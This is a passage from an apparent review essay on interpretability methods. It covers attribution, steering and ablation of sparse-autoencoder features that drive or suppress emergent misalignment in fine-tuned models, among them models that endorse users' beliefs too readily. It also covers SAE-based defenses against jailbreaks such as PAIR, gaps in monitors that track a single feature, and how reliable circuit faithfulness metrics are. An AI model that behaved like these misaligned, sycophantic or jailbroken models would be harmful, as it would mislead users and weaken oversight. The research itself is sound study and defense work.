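The vector a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The vector g is the slope of the model's loss on the answer, and the loss is lower when the answer is more probable. The formula therefore multiplies how much the answer's probability depends on the feature by how far the activation along the feature's direction is from its average. A feature that is 5 units above average has an attribution of 0 if changing it doesn't affect the loss. A feature only 1 unit above average has an attribution of 0.4 if each unit lowers the loss by 0.4. Ranking the features by activity would wrongly put the first above the second.

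This is a linear approximation, like attribution patching, and both fail when the slope changes between the two values. Dupre la Tour and Mossing took a model trained on inaccurate health information, collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, and subtracted the attribution for the good answer from that for the bad one to focus on misalignment. They steered the model with the top 100 features by this difference and with the top 100 by change in activity. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer the model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

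They repeated the procedure with 148 pairs of answers from a model that, much like the one in the Sydney example, sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. Unexpectedly, the same feature ranked first in both cases. The feature, which the researchers called "provocative", is associated with outrage and extreme rhetoric. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature in either list. This is impressive control, but it is puzzling to treat the feature as the location of both behaviors, because agreeing too readily with a user and recommending crimes do not look like the same behavior.

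The first search also considered only features that became more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also from December 2025, describes a search among the 1,000 features that weakened most. Many of those most effective at suppressing misalignment relate to answering questions or giving advice. The feature that weakened most, which OpenAI called the "assistant persona" feature, is strongly active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent.

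Suppressing these features in the original model, however, often did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI therefore distinguishes "active drivers" of misalignment, such as the toxic persona, from "protective features", such as the assistant persona. An invented rule shows how this asymmetry could arise. Let P be the activity of a toxic persona and A that of an assistant persona, and suppose a model misbehaves when P − A is greater than 0.5. The original model has P = 0 and A = 1. Switching A off brings P − A to 0, so the model still behaves well, while raising P to 2 brings it to 1, so the model misbehaves. Now suppose fine-tuning leaves P = 1 and A = 0, so that P − A is again 1. Either lowering P to 0 or restoring A to 1 fixes the model. Both features are effective ways to control the behavior under this rule, but the behavior depends on the difference between them, so an account that mentions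 only P is incomplete.

The December results thus weaken a claim that misalignment is located in the toxic persona feature, but not the claim that the feature controls it. Steering with the feature still works as Wang and colleagues reported. The claim of control survives partly because it is weaker, since finding a second control does not refute the first. It is also incomplete, so a monitor that tracked only the toxic persona could miss a model in which the assistant features had weakened and something else was driving the misbehavior.

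### The same features in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested whether the findings hold outside OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on bad medical, legal and security advice. They then listed the features whose activity changed most in each model and chose about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or similar themes. About a fifth of these could induce misalignment. Features chosen at random from the same lists almost never did, so the effect does not come from simply disturbing the model.

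In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning the same model on bad advice produced them at most 35% of the time. Steering can therefore have a larger effect than the fine-tuning it is supposed to explain. Steering measures what a feature can do when someone amplifies it, which may be more than the feature did in the fine-tuned model.

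Vetter and colleagues also found that the features that were best at inducing misalignment in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B did not consistently suppress it across the three domains. Similarly, in the sycophancy experiments, directions that could cause the behavior were not necessary for it. Restoring weakened features again worked well. In Gemma 2 9B, for instance, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misalignment after medical fine-tuning from 27.5% to 1.25%, but it would be odd to locate the misalignment in the model's lack of polite uncertainty.

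### Why activity is a poor guide to interventions

In these four models, the size of a feature's change in activity did not correlate with the effect of steering it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why this can happen. Researchers commonly find features by scoring how closely their activity follows a behavior across ordinary prompts. These scores reflect only the combinations of activations those prompts produce, and editing one feature usually creates a combination that none of them produced. Two models could behave identically on every observed prompt and still respond to the edit in opposite ways, so researchers cannot determine the edit's effect from the score without further assumptions.

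In the simplest example, two numbers, x₁ and x₂, are equal on all ordinary inputs, and the output copies x₂. Raising x₁ alone therefore doesn't change the output. A linear probe (a regression of the output on x₁) wrongly predicts that it will, because x₁ and the output rise together across ordinary inputs.

Guo and colleagues compared these predictions with interventions on GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. When they ablated single features, predictions from the model's slopes, the same basic quantity that latent attribution uses, had the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with only 17 to 35% for predictions from linear probes. The probes scored low partly because they read only the last token of the prompt. They therefore predicted no change for the many features that were active only earlier, and the scoring counts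 that as wrong. But sets of features chosen by attribution also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, in every combination of model and task.

This criticism applies to the ranking that Wang and colleagues used to choose which 1,000 of 2.1 million features to test. It does not undermine OpenAI's original claims, because the researchers then steered the model with those features.

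### Steering without an explanation

Control does not require a small or readable set of features either. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to defend models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They compared the features active on the words of a harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. They used a statistical test to select the features that shifted consistently, and their defense pushed those features back towards their values without the jailbreak.

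The team chose the features using five kinds of jailbreak, but the defense also worked against others, including PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites its prompt until it succeeds. On a scale where 1 is completely safe, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.173 under PAIR. The defense raised this to 0.667 without lowering any one measure of general ability by more than 0.25. Within the same limit, steering with the average difference in raw activations reached only 0.183.

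Strong protection often required tens to hundreds of features, and inspecting them did not explain the behavior. When Assogba and colleagues examined the top 25 features in Llama, the first responded to text about free speech and assembly, which seems relevant. The second showed no clear pattern, and the third responded to stories about musicians, many of which mentioned dangerous behavior. They conclude that interpreting single features as mechanistic explanations "remains quite challenging". All 25 features did become less active under a jailbreak, which suggests that jailbreaks often work by suppressing parts of the model's response to the harmful request.

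The method's mathematics also helps explain why a few features can control a behavior without explaining it. The defense adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after changing the features, so the features do not need to capture the whole activation. Once the features and strength are fixed, the intervention only adds one precomputed vector to the activation, so the finished defense no longer needs the SAE that helped find that vector.

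### Whether better selection turns a control into a location

Researchers who want to locate behaviors can reply that these failures come from choosing features badly. Ranking features by activity finds those that accompany the behavior, and steering shows which of them could cause it. Attribution comes closer to locating the behavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that slopes alone find the features that could most strongly cause an answer, while attribution also requires that the features were active when the model produced it. If each improvement in selection finds features with larger effects, a good enough method might eventually find the features that the model actually uses, and there might be only a few of them.

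The evidence supports the first part of this reply. Attribution finds more causal features, and the assistant persona was found through a wider search, not a new theory. But a list of features with large individual effects may leave out part of the cause. For example, if two features form an OR gate, scoring each feature separately can give both a value near zero. Guo and colleagues accordingly treat whether a feature is necessary, sufficient or the only mechanism as a broader question than their own.

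To show that the features they selected locate misalignment as well as control it, researchers would have to test those features as a group. They would ablate the toxic persona, the provocative feature, and any others that attribution finds, and check whether misalignment disappears. They would then keep only those features active and check whether it returns. The steering experiments on emergent misalignment left the rest of the model running, so they can't show whether the group is sufficient on its own. It is unclear how to test the assistant persona this way, because that feature contributes to misalignment by being weak.

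## The view that the tests cannot single out one location

On a third view, a team would not have located misalignment even if this group test showed that it disappeared without the chosen features and returned when only those features were active. A different group of features might pass the same tests, and if the two explanations were incompatible, the results would give no reason to prefer either.

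A set of features can get perfect scores for faithfulness and circuit completeness even if another set would do just as well, because a component outside the set may be able to replace only part of it. For example, a model might agree with the user about Sydney whenever feature X ("the user has stated an opinion") is active along with either Y or Z, two features that promote agreement. X and Y alone reproduce the agreement, and removing them leaves Z, which has no effect without X. Faithfulness is therefore 1 and completeness is 0, both perfect scores. X and Z get the same scores, so the tests can't show whether the second step happens in Y or in Z. All three features together would pass too, but a team that had found X and Y would have no reason to look for Z.

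### Every explanation of a very small network

Nobody can test every possible circuit in a language model, so it is hard to know how many such rivals one contains. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to test every circuit. They asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, a statistical term for quantities that the data can determine uniquely.

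Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They then ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Next, they tried to read each of these circuits as a set of logic gates. A neuron can count as a gate if some cutoff divides its activations into the zeros and ones that the gate would produce. The circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

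One neuron from another network of the same size can be read as either of two logic gates. Its activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are 1. With a low cutoff, the neuron is off only when both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. With a higher cutoff, it is on only when both inputs are 0, which makes it a NOR gate. Each reading fits into several complete and correct accounts of how the network computes XOR.

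Méloux and colleagues also started from a formula for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They replaced the values of those neurons with values from a different input and checked that the output changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas, but found 159 ways of assigning steps to neurons that passed every check, including some for each formula. So neither the algorithm nor its place in the network was unique.

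As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the effect leveled off after four gates. This gives some hope that language models have fewer explanations, since they have to use their components for many tasks.

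The counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because the circuit search tested sufficiency but not necessity and counted a circuit with a harmless extra connection as a new one. But the search that started from formulas used a stricter causal test and dropped assignments that a broader one already covered, and it still found 159. Méloux and colleagues also point out that choosing the simplest explanation would mean rejecting an entirely different one just because it has one more node. Faithfulness cannot decide between explanations that are all perfectly faithful, whether or not it ranks imperfect ones correctly.

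It is less clear how far the result extends beyond toy networks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each. They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants only to predict or control a model can use any explanation that works, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. However, someone who accepts any working explanation can no longer claim to have found where the behavior happens.

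### Thousands of defensible analyses

An exhaustive count is impossible for a language model, but a researcher can repeat the search for a circuit with different reasonable settings and see whether the answer changes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) did this for GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John.

The purpose was to assess circuits as legal evidence. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of what people need to interpret the outputs. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions that affect them. A provider could base these documents on a circuit. Mahale argues that such evidence is worth filing only if a second competent analyst, using the same software on the same system,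 would file something compatible.

To test this, Mahale varied seven choices: the objective for scoring connections, the type of ablation, the altered prompts that supply replacement values, the performance measure, the threshold for circuit size, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale planned 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven scoring objectives crashed on this task, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of those, and the other 7,561 each produced a circuit.

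A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement like one a provider might file. Mahale wrote versions for people who oversee the system and for people affected by its decisions, each at three levels of detail. The main version states whether the circuit lies mostly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether its size is sparse, moderate or distributed.

The circuits had very little in common. For the median pair, only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. To compare the statements, Mahale calculated a flip rate, the probability that two different analyses lead to different statements:

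flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of analyses, n is the number that produce a given statement, and the sum runs over all statements. If ten analyses split six to four between two statements, the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 0.53. For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, that a distributed circuit in the early layers produces the behavior, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common, that a sparse circuit in the late layers produces it, came from 28.5%. Even the most lenient standard Mahale considered would require 80% of the analyses to agree.

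The two statements that Mahale treats as contradictory may be compatible, because a sparse late circuit could be the final step of a distributed one that starts earlier. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, so some of the disagreement is about how much of the mechanism to include rather than where it is. The comparison among circuits of equal size is therefore more informative.

| Pairs of circuits compared | Flip rate, discovered circuits (%) | Flip rate, random circuits (%) |
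|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| Equal size | 27.5 | 42.3 |
| Equal size, statement gives layers only | 27.1 | 38.2 |

The discovered circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size, so the searches revealed something about the model. The top row gives the opposite impression because large random circuits touch every component and all lead to the same statement.

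Agreeing on one setting in advance would not solve the problem. When Mahale compared only analyses with the same performance measure, the most influential of the seven choices, 59.4% of pairs still differed. Even the 27.1% in the last row is high for an audit, since more than a quarter of pairs of analysts would place the behavior in different parts of the model. But the study covers only one small model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it when the study appeared in August 2026.

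### Different circuits for one computation

The main reply to this kind of result is that two circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, after which the model has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They searched for a circuit three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits. The search goes through the model's connections and removes each one whose ablation barely changes the output.

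The circuits were both sufficient and necessary. In the four larger models, each circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the rest. Yet in Pythia-1.4B, pairs of circuits for the same band of words overlapped by an average of only 38.5%, measured in the same way as Mahale's 4%. Pairs for different bands overlapped by an average of 36.6%. Like the imaginary sets with Y and Z, these circuits each passed both tests but shared only some of their parts.

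If rare words had a mechanism of their own, connections the search selected only for rare words should help mainly with rare words. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those specific to one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97% as large as the gain on the condition the added connections came from. They also swapped the activation at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output changed to the other prompt's target word at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

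These results would mean little if the method always found a single mechanism, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Connections specific to one rule did not help these six models with the other, so the method can detect distinct mechanisms when they exist.

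Mahale tested whether the same explanation could account for the variation in GPT-2's circuits. Interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same examples. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, but some agreement is bound to occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average kappa was 0.015, which implies a chance agreement of about 59.7%. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not different forms of the same mechanism.

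Mahale also correctly predicted that the statements would differ more than the circuits' behavior. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs, while pairs of circuits disagreed on 39.7% of examples. Among pairs of equal size, however, the gap was smaller than the margin set in advance at six of the ten sizes. The wording of the statements therefore does not explain the disagreement in general.

The low kappa is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right on only about half of the examples. Circuits that perform so badly may have little in common because they barely work. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, but their kappa mostly measures whether their few mistakes fall on the same examples, and is little evidence of how they get the other answers right.

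The choice of search method may also have contributed. Mahale used slope-based attribution methods, one of which Bayat Makou and colleagues tried on the copying task. It selected largely different connections from those their own search found. In all but the smallest model, its circuits kept 2 to 15% of the accuracy, while circuits of the same size from their search kept 79 to 99%. An auditor could reasonably reject circuits that perform so poorly, which might remove much of the disagreement.

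However, Mahale's point about chance agreement also applies to the reply. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of examples in the four larger models. Circuits in Pythia-1.4B were right on about 88% of examples, and two such circuits would agree on 79% even if their mistakes were unrelated (0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79). In Pythia-410M, where accuracy was 96%, they would agree on 92%. The case for a single mechanism therefore depends on the much more convincing experiments with added connections and swapped activations.

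Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. One good method could find many circuits for a single computation, and analysts using different methods could still report circuits that are not interchangeable. In both cases, a single search is not enough to justify calling its result *the* location of the behavior.

Repeating the search helps narrow down the location. On the copying task, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. The connections common to all five were concentrated in attention heads already known for copying. Some of these heads attend to the previous word, and others find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it. So the location may be fairly definite at the level of these heads,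 even though the list of individual connections is not.

### Dictionaries that fit equally well

The circuits in both studies consist of attention heads and MLPs. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether circuits made of learned features vary in the same way. Such circuits also depend on the dictionary of features, which can change from one training run to the next, as with Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders.

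Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good dictionary can be recognized by people's ability to understand its features and edit them with the expected results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they restricted what an SAE can learn by giving each feature a random direction and requiring it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that direction throughout training. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

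These nearly random SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones. One test measures whether a language model can describe a feature and then use the description to predict when the feature is active. The nearly random SAEs scored 0.87 on it, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90. On detecting a concept such as sentiment from individual features, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, respectively. On editing one fact without disturbing others, such as moving Paris to Japan while its inhabitants still speak French, they were 0.73 and 0.72. A readable feature that permits clean edits is therefore not necessarily one that the model uses. This weakens the case that features locate a behavior, which relied partly on people being able to understand the features.

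"Nearly random" overstates how random these directions are. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, the main model in these experiments, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the restricted SAEs still had plenty of room to learn. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the SAEs reproduced 58% of the variance in the activations instead of 85%, and the editing score fell to around 0.6. Training clearly contributes something that random directions lack. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

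Their other experiment used artificial data whose true directions were known. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequently active. The fourth recovered 43% of the directions.

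A better training procedure might fix that. But Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for one simple kind of signal even perfect reconstruction does not determine the features. The signal is one-dimensional, meaning that every activation is a multiple a of the same direction v. The obvious dictionary has one feature along v and another along −v for negative values. Yet a pair of tilted features works just as well:

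d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v, and θ is any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. If a is positive and both features have activity a / (2 cos θ), their parts along u cancel and the sum is exactly a·v. Two more features pointing the opposite way represent negative values of a. Each choice of θ gives a different dictionary with no reconstruction error, so there are infinitely many such dictionaries. The proof requires at least three dimensions and four features, and two features must be allowed to be active at once.

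Suppose a model's activation is (6, 0, 0). One dictionary contains the features (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0). With an activity of 5 each, they contribute (3, 4, 0) and (3, −4, 0), which add up to (6, 0, 0). Another dictionary contains (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which produce the same sum with the same activities. Neither dictionary contains the direction of the activation itself. Each feature in the first dictionary has a cosine of only 0.36 with either feature in the second, and a larger angle between the features and the activation would bring this cosine as close to zero as desired.

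Ablation could make the problem worse. Removing the first dictionary's first feature leaves an activation of (3, −4, 0), which has lost half the signal and gained a sideways component of −4. If this disrupts later layers, the feature will appear necessary to the model, although its sideways part only cancelled its partner's.

Some real activations are nearly one-dimensional. Many language models produce a few extremely large values, so 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan examined lies along a single direction. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points and ranked the features by importance, measured by how much damage ablating each one did. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The two Gemma models, in which the main direction was less dominant,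 did not have this problem.

The ambiguity about the dominant direction is largely avoidable. In the example, the tilted features need a total activity of 10, while a single feature along the signal needs only 6, so a penalty on total activity, like the one Cunningham and colleagues used to train their SAEs, favors the single feature. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs, which otherwise limited only the number of active features, and the share of top features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%, so someone comparing the dictionaries on these measures alone would have had no reason to prefer the more reproducible one.

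Another remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, however, only 44–68% of features recurred with this remedy.

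## Whether faithfulness scores pick the better explanation

Few circuits in real language models get perfect faithfulness scores, so researchers seldom have to choose between explanations that tie. They usually prefer the one with the higher score. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna et al. (2024) argue that studying a circuit instead of the full model makes sense only if the rest of the model can be removed without changing its behavior. They compared two search methods whose circuits both shared many components with circuits from earlier causal experiments, but one method's circuits were more faithful. Researchers therefore need to measure a circuit's faithfulness directly rather than infer it from resemblance to a known circuit.

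That is a good reason to measure faithfulness. It is less clear that the circuit with the higher score is closer to the model's own mechanism, and the three views disagree about this. Anyone who treats a small sufficient set of features as the location of a behavior has to assume that it is. Someone who only wants to control the behavior doesn't need that assumption, because they can test control directly.

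### Changing the test and keeping the circuit

Mahale varied the settings of a search to see which circuits came out. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) ran a simpler experiment, varying only the test while keeping the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had proposed for the sentence about Mary and John. The original score was 87% of the full model's logit difference. It fell when Miller and colleagues used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, or ablated at every token position instead of selected ones. Some combinations of settings gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

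A faithfulness score even depends on whether you average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The original study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

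A tiny transformer with a known algorithm, its weights compiled from a program, shows why no replacement value is simply the correct one. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses the position of each character, which it receives through a particular connection. Resampling replaces the connection's value with the value from another text, but positions are the same in every text, so the information stays in place and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation deletes the information, which makes the connection look essential. Earlier researchers had defined the true circuit by zero ablation and then faulted three search methods, all based on resampling, for missing part of it. All three methods scored perfectly when the true circuit was defined by resampling instead.

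The score also depends on whether the test keeps only the connections a researcher selected or every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that most circuit studies do something like the latter, and that it raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points on their copying task. For the Mary and John circuit, however, Miller and colleagues got higher scores by keeping only the selected connections, perhaps because some of the others work against the right answer.

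In a post from a 2023–24 research training program, Niels and Iván describe a toy model in which whether a part looks necessary depends on how researchers group the parts. One part does the task, and two others always output −1 and +1, which cancel. Zero-ablating either constant part alone ruins the output, so both seem necessary, but zero-ablating them together as one unit changes nothing.

Different output measures can also rank the same two circuits in opposite orders. Suppose the full model in the Sydney example gives "yes" a probability of 60%, "no" 20%, and all other words 20% between them. With invented numbers:

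| | "Yes" (%) | "No" (%) | Other words (%) | Ratio of "yes" to "no" | KL divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 60 | 20 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 30 | 10 | 60 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Circuit B | 60 | 10 | 30 | 6 | 0.06 |

The logit difference depends only on the ratio of "yes" to "no", so circuit A matches the model exactly and circuit B overshoots. KL divergence covers all the words and favors B by a wide margin. (The figures assume that each circuit divides the last group of words in the same proportions as the full model.)

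Faithfulness scores often overshoot 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) built circuits from SAE features for temporarily ambiguous sentences. One circuit in Pythia-70M had a faithfulness of 3.48, and one in a Gemma model had 0.07. The scores approached 1 as the researchers added more features, but not steadily. A circuit's good score can therefore depend partly on how many features the researchers chose to include.

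### Misranking

A defender of faithfulness scores can accept that each combination of settings tests a different question, because researchers can choose one question and compare circuits on it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that comparison picks the better explanation.

The comparisons covered fourteen tasks. Four have published circuits in small language models, including the Mary and John task and Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. The other ten use small benchmark models whose computation is known. Each comparison used two circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit may do better simply by retaining more of the model.

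Each circuit got two numbers. Its faithfulness, F, was the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's on 100 prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Its held-out agreement, Q, was how often it gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, including the model's mistakes. On Greater-Than, Q was instead how often the circuit chose a later year. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower Q, the score misranks the pair when

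Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Suppose explanation B agrees with the model on 95% of prompts and explanation W on 90%, but W has the higher faithfulness score, F. Choosing by faithfulness would then select W, whose agreement with the model is five percentage points lower.

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues edited known circuits instead of searching for new ones. In each circuit, they replaced anywhere from one component to three quarters of them with components from outside the circuit. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits in the four language-model tasks. On Greater-Than, switching to zero ablation raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the wrongly preferred circuit was 25.5 points worse on average. When the edits had replaced half of the published circuit's connections, faithfulness under zero ablation ranked the edited version above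 the published one in 26 of 30 comparisons. The published circuit chose a valid year 99.7% of the time, while these edited versions averaged 56%.

The second experiment compared circuits from four common search methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time. EAP estimates their effects from slopes, EAP-IG averages the slopes over several steps, and Edge-SP trains an on/off switch for each connection. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs in the four language-model tasks, with the average loss in percentage points in brackets.

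| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 (1.8) | 23.1 (2.6) | 44.1 (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.1) | 46.2 (1.5) | 37.6 (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6 (0.9) | 25.2 (1.3) | 39.9 (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 (2.0) | 18.8 (4.3) | 42.9 (11.8) |

With resampling, the worse circuit got the higher score in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs. The losses in that column are small, however, and many of the errors are between circuits of nearly equal quality. EAP-IG has the highest error rate, but its circuits averaged 98% on the Mary and John task and 99.7% on Greater-Than, so they differ little in quality. Faithfulness under resampling looks unreliable for picking the best of several good circuits, but fairly safe for avoiding terrible ones. Zero ablation is less reliable even for avoiding terrible circuits.

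Other output measures don't solve the problem. Under resampling, logit difference and probability difference misranked these pairs about as often as KL divergence did. Across all three ablations, the three measures all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, though it was worse by at least five points in only 144 of those. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports results from several tests and kinds of ablation because relying on a single score can reverse the ranking of methods. This exposes disagreements between tests, but a circuit that does well on several measures can still be the worse one.

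### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors partly to what they call context distortion. Ablation leaves a circuit's components in place but gives some of them different inputs than they would receive in the intact model. The score then partly measures how well the circuit tolerates these changes.

Suppose a component activates when its inputs add up to more than 4. In the intact model, it gets 2 from the rest of the circuit and a constant 3 from outside. Resampling replaces the outside input with its value from another prompt, which is also 3, so the component still activates. Zero ablation removes the 3, so the component gets only 2 and stays inactive. A rival circuit that lacks this useful component is harmed less by zero ablation and may score higher.

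To test the explanation, the researchers chose 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts and lost at least half a point. Without changing either circuit, they restored some of the ablated signals to the intact model's values for the same prompt. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair and checked the successful ones on separate prompts. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one set reversed the ranking on both groups of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. The original ablation used resampling in half of the pairs, and restoration reversed the ranking in 49 of those 50, so signals from real prompts can also distort the context.

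This is good evidence that the replacements contribute to the errors, but researchers could not use the repair with the 96% success rate, because they would have to know which circuit was better before they could tell which signals to restore. The restored signals may also carry information that the circuit could not compute by itself.

One weakness of Q as the standard of comparison is that it is also an ablation test, because each circuit gives its held-out answers while resampling replaces the rest of the model. The 53.4% on Greater-Than is therefore a disagreement between two ablations, of the kind that Miller and colleagues described. When both numbers come from resampling, much of the difference may come from the output measure. The size of a change in probabilities does not determine whether the top answer changes, because even a small change can flip it when two answers are close.

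Some independent evidence supports siding with Q. The ten benchmark circuits whose computation is known score between 97 and 100% on it, and edited circuits generally score lower as the edits grow. But the published circuit for another of the four tasks, completing the documentation of a Python function, scores only 34%. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism, so their result is about which circuit behaves more like the model.

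A circuit can pass the test used to find it without working the way the model does. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes 100 searches for a circuit that predicts the pronoun in sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The searches used only sentences whose two names differ in gender, so a circuit could choose the pronoun from the first name's gender or from the opposite of the second name's. Seventy-seven searches reached the target loss, and many of these found only the second rule. When both names had the same gender, the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, while the full model averaged 81%.

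The post also identifies a distortion that can make a small circuit look stronger than it was in the intact model. Just before a model produces its output, it rescales its activations to a standard size. When a search removes most of the contributions, this step amplifies the few that remain. Holding the scaling at its original values led to much larger circuits for the same loss. It also made the pronoun problem rarer in a larger model but more common in a smaller one.

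Patching can even succeed through a route that the model never uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes an example from a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues. An activation with two numbers can illustrate the problem. The first number is 1 if the user's claim is false and −1 if it is true, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, although later layers would respond if it changed. An experimenter takes the activation (1, 0) and patches in the value from (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction (1, 1), which gives (0, −1). Later layers respond to the change in the second number, and the answer changes. The experimenter might conclude that the diagonal direction carries the model's knowledge of whether the claim is true, even though the model was not using that direction.

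### Averages and individual prompts

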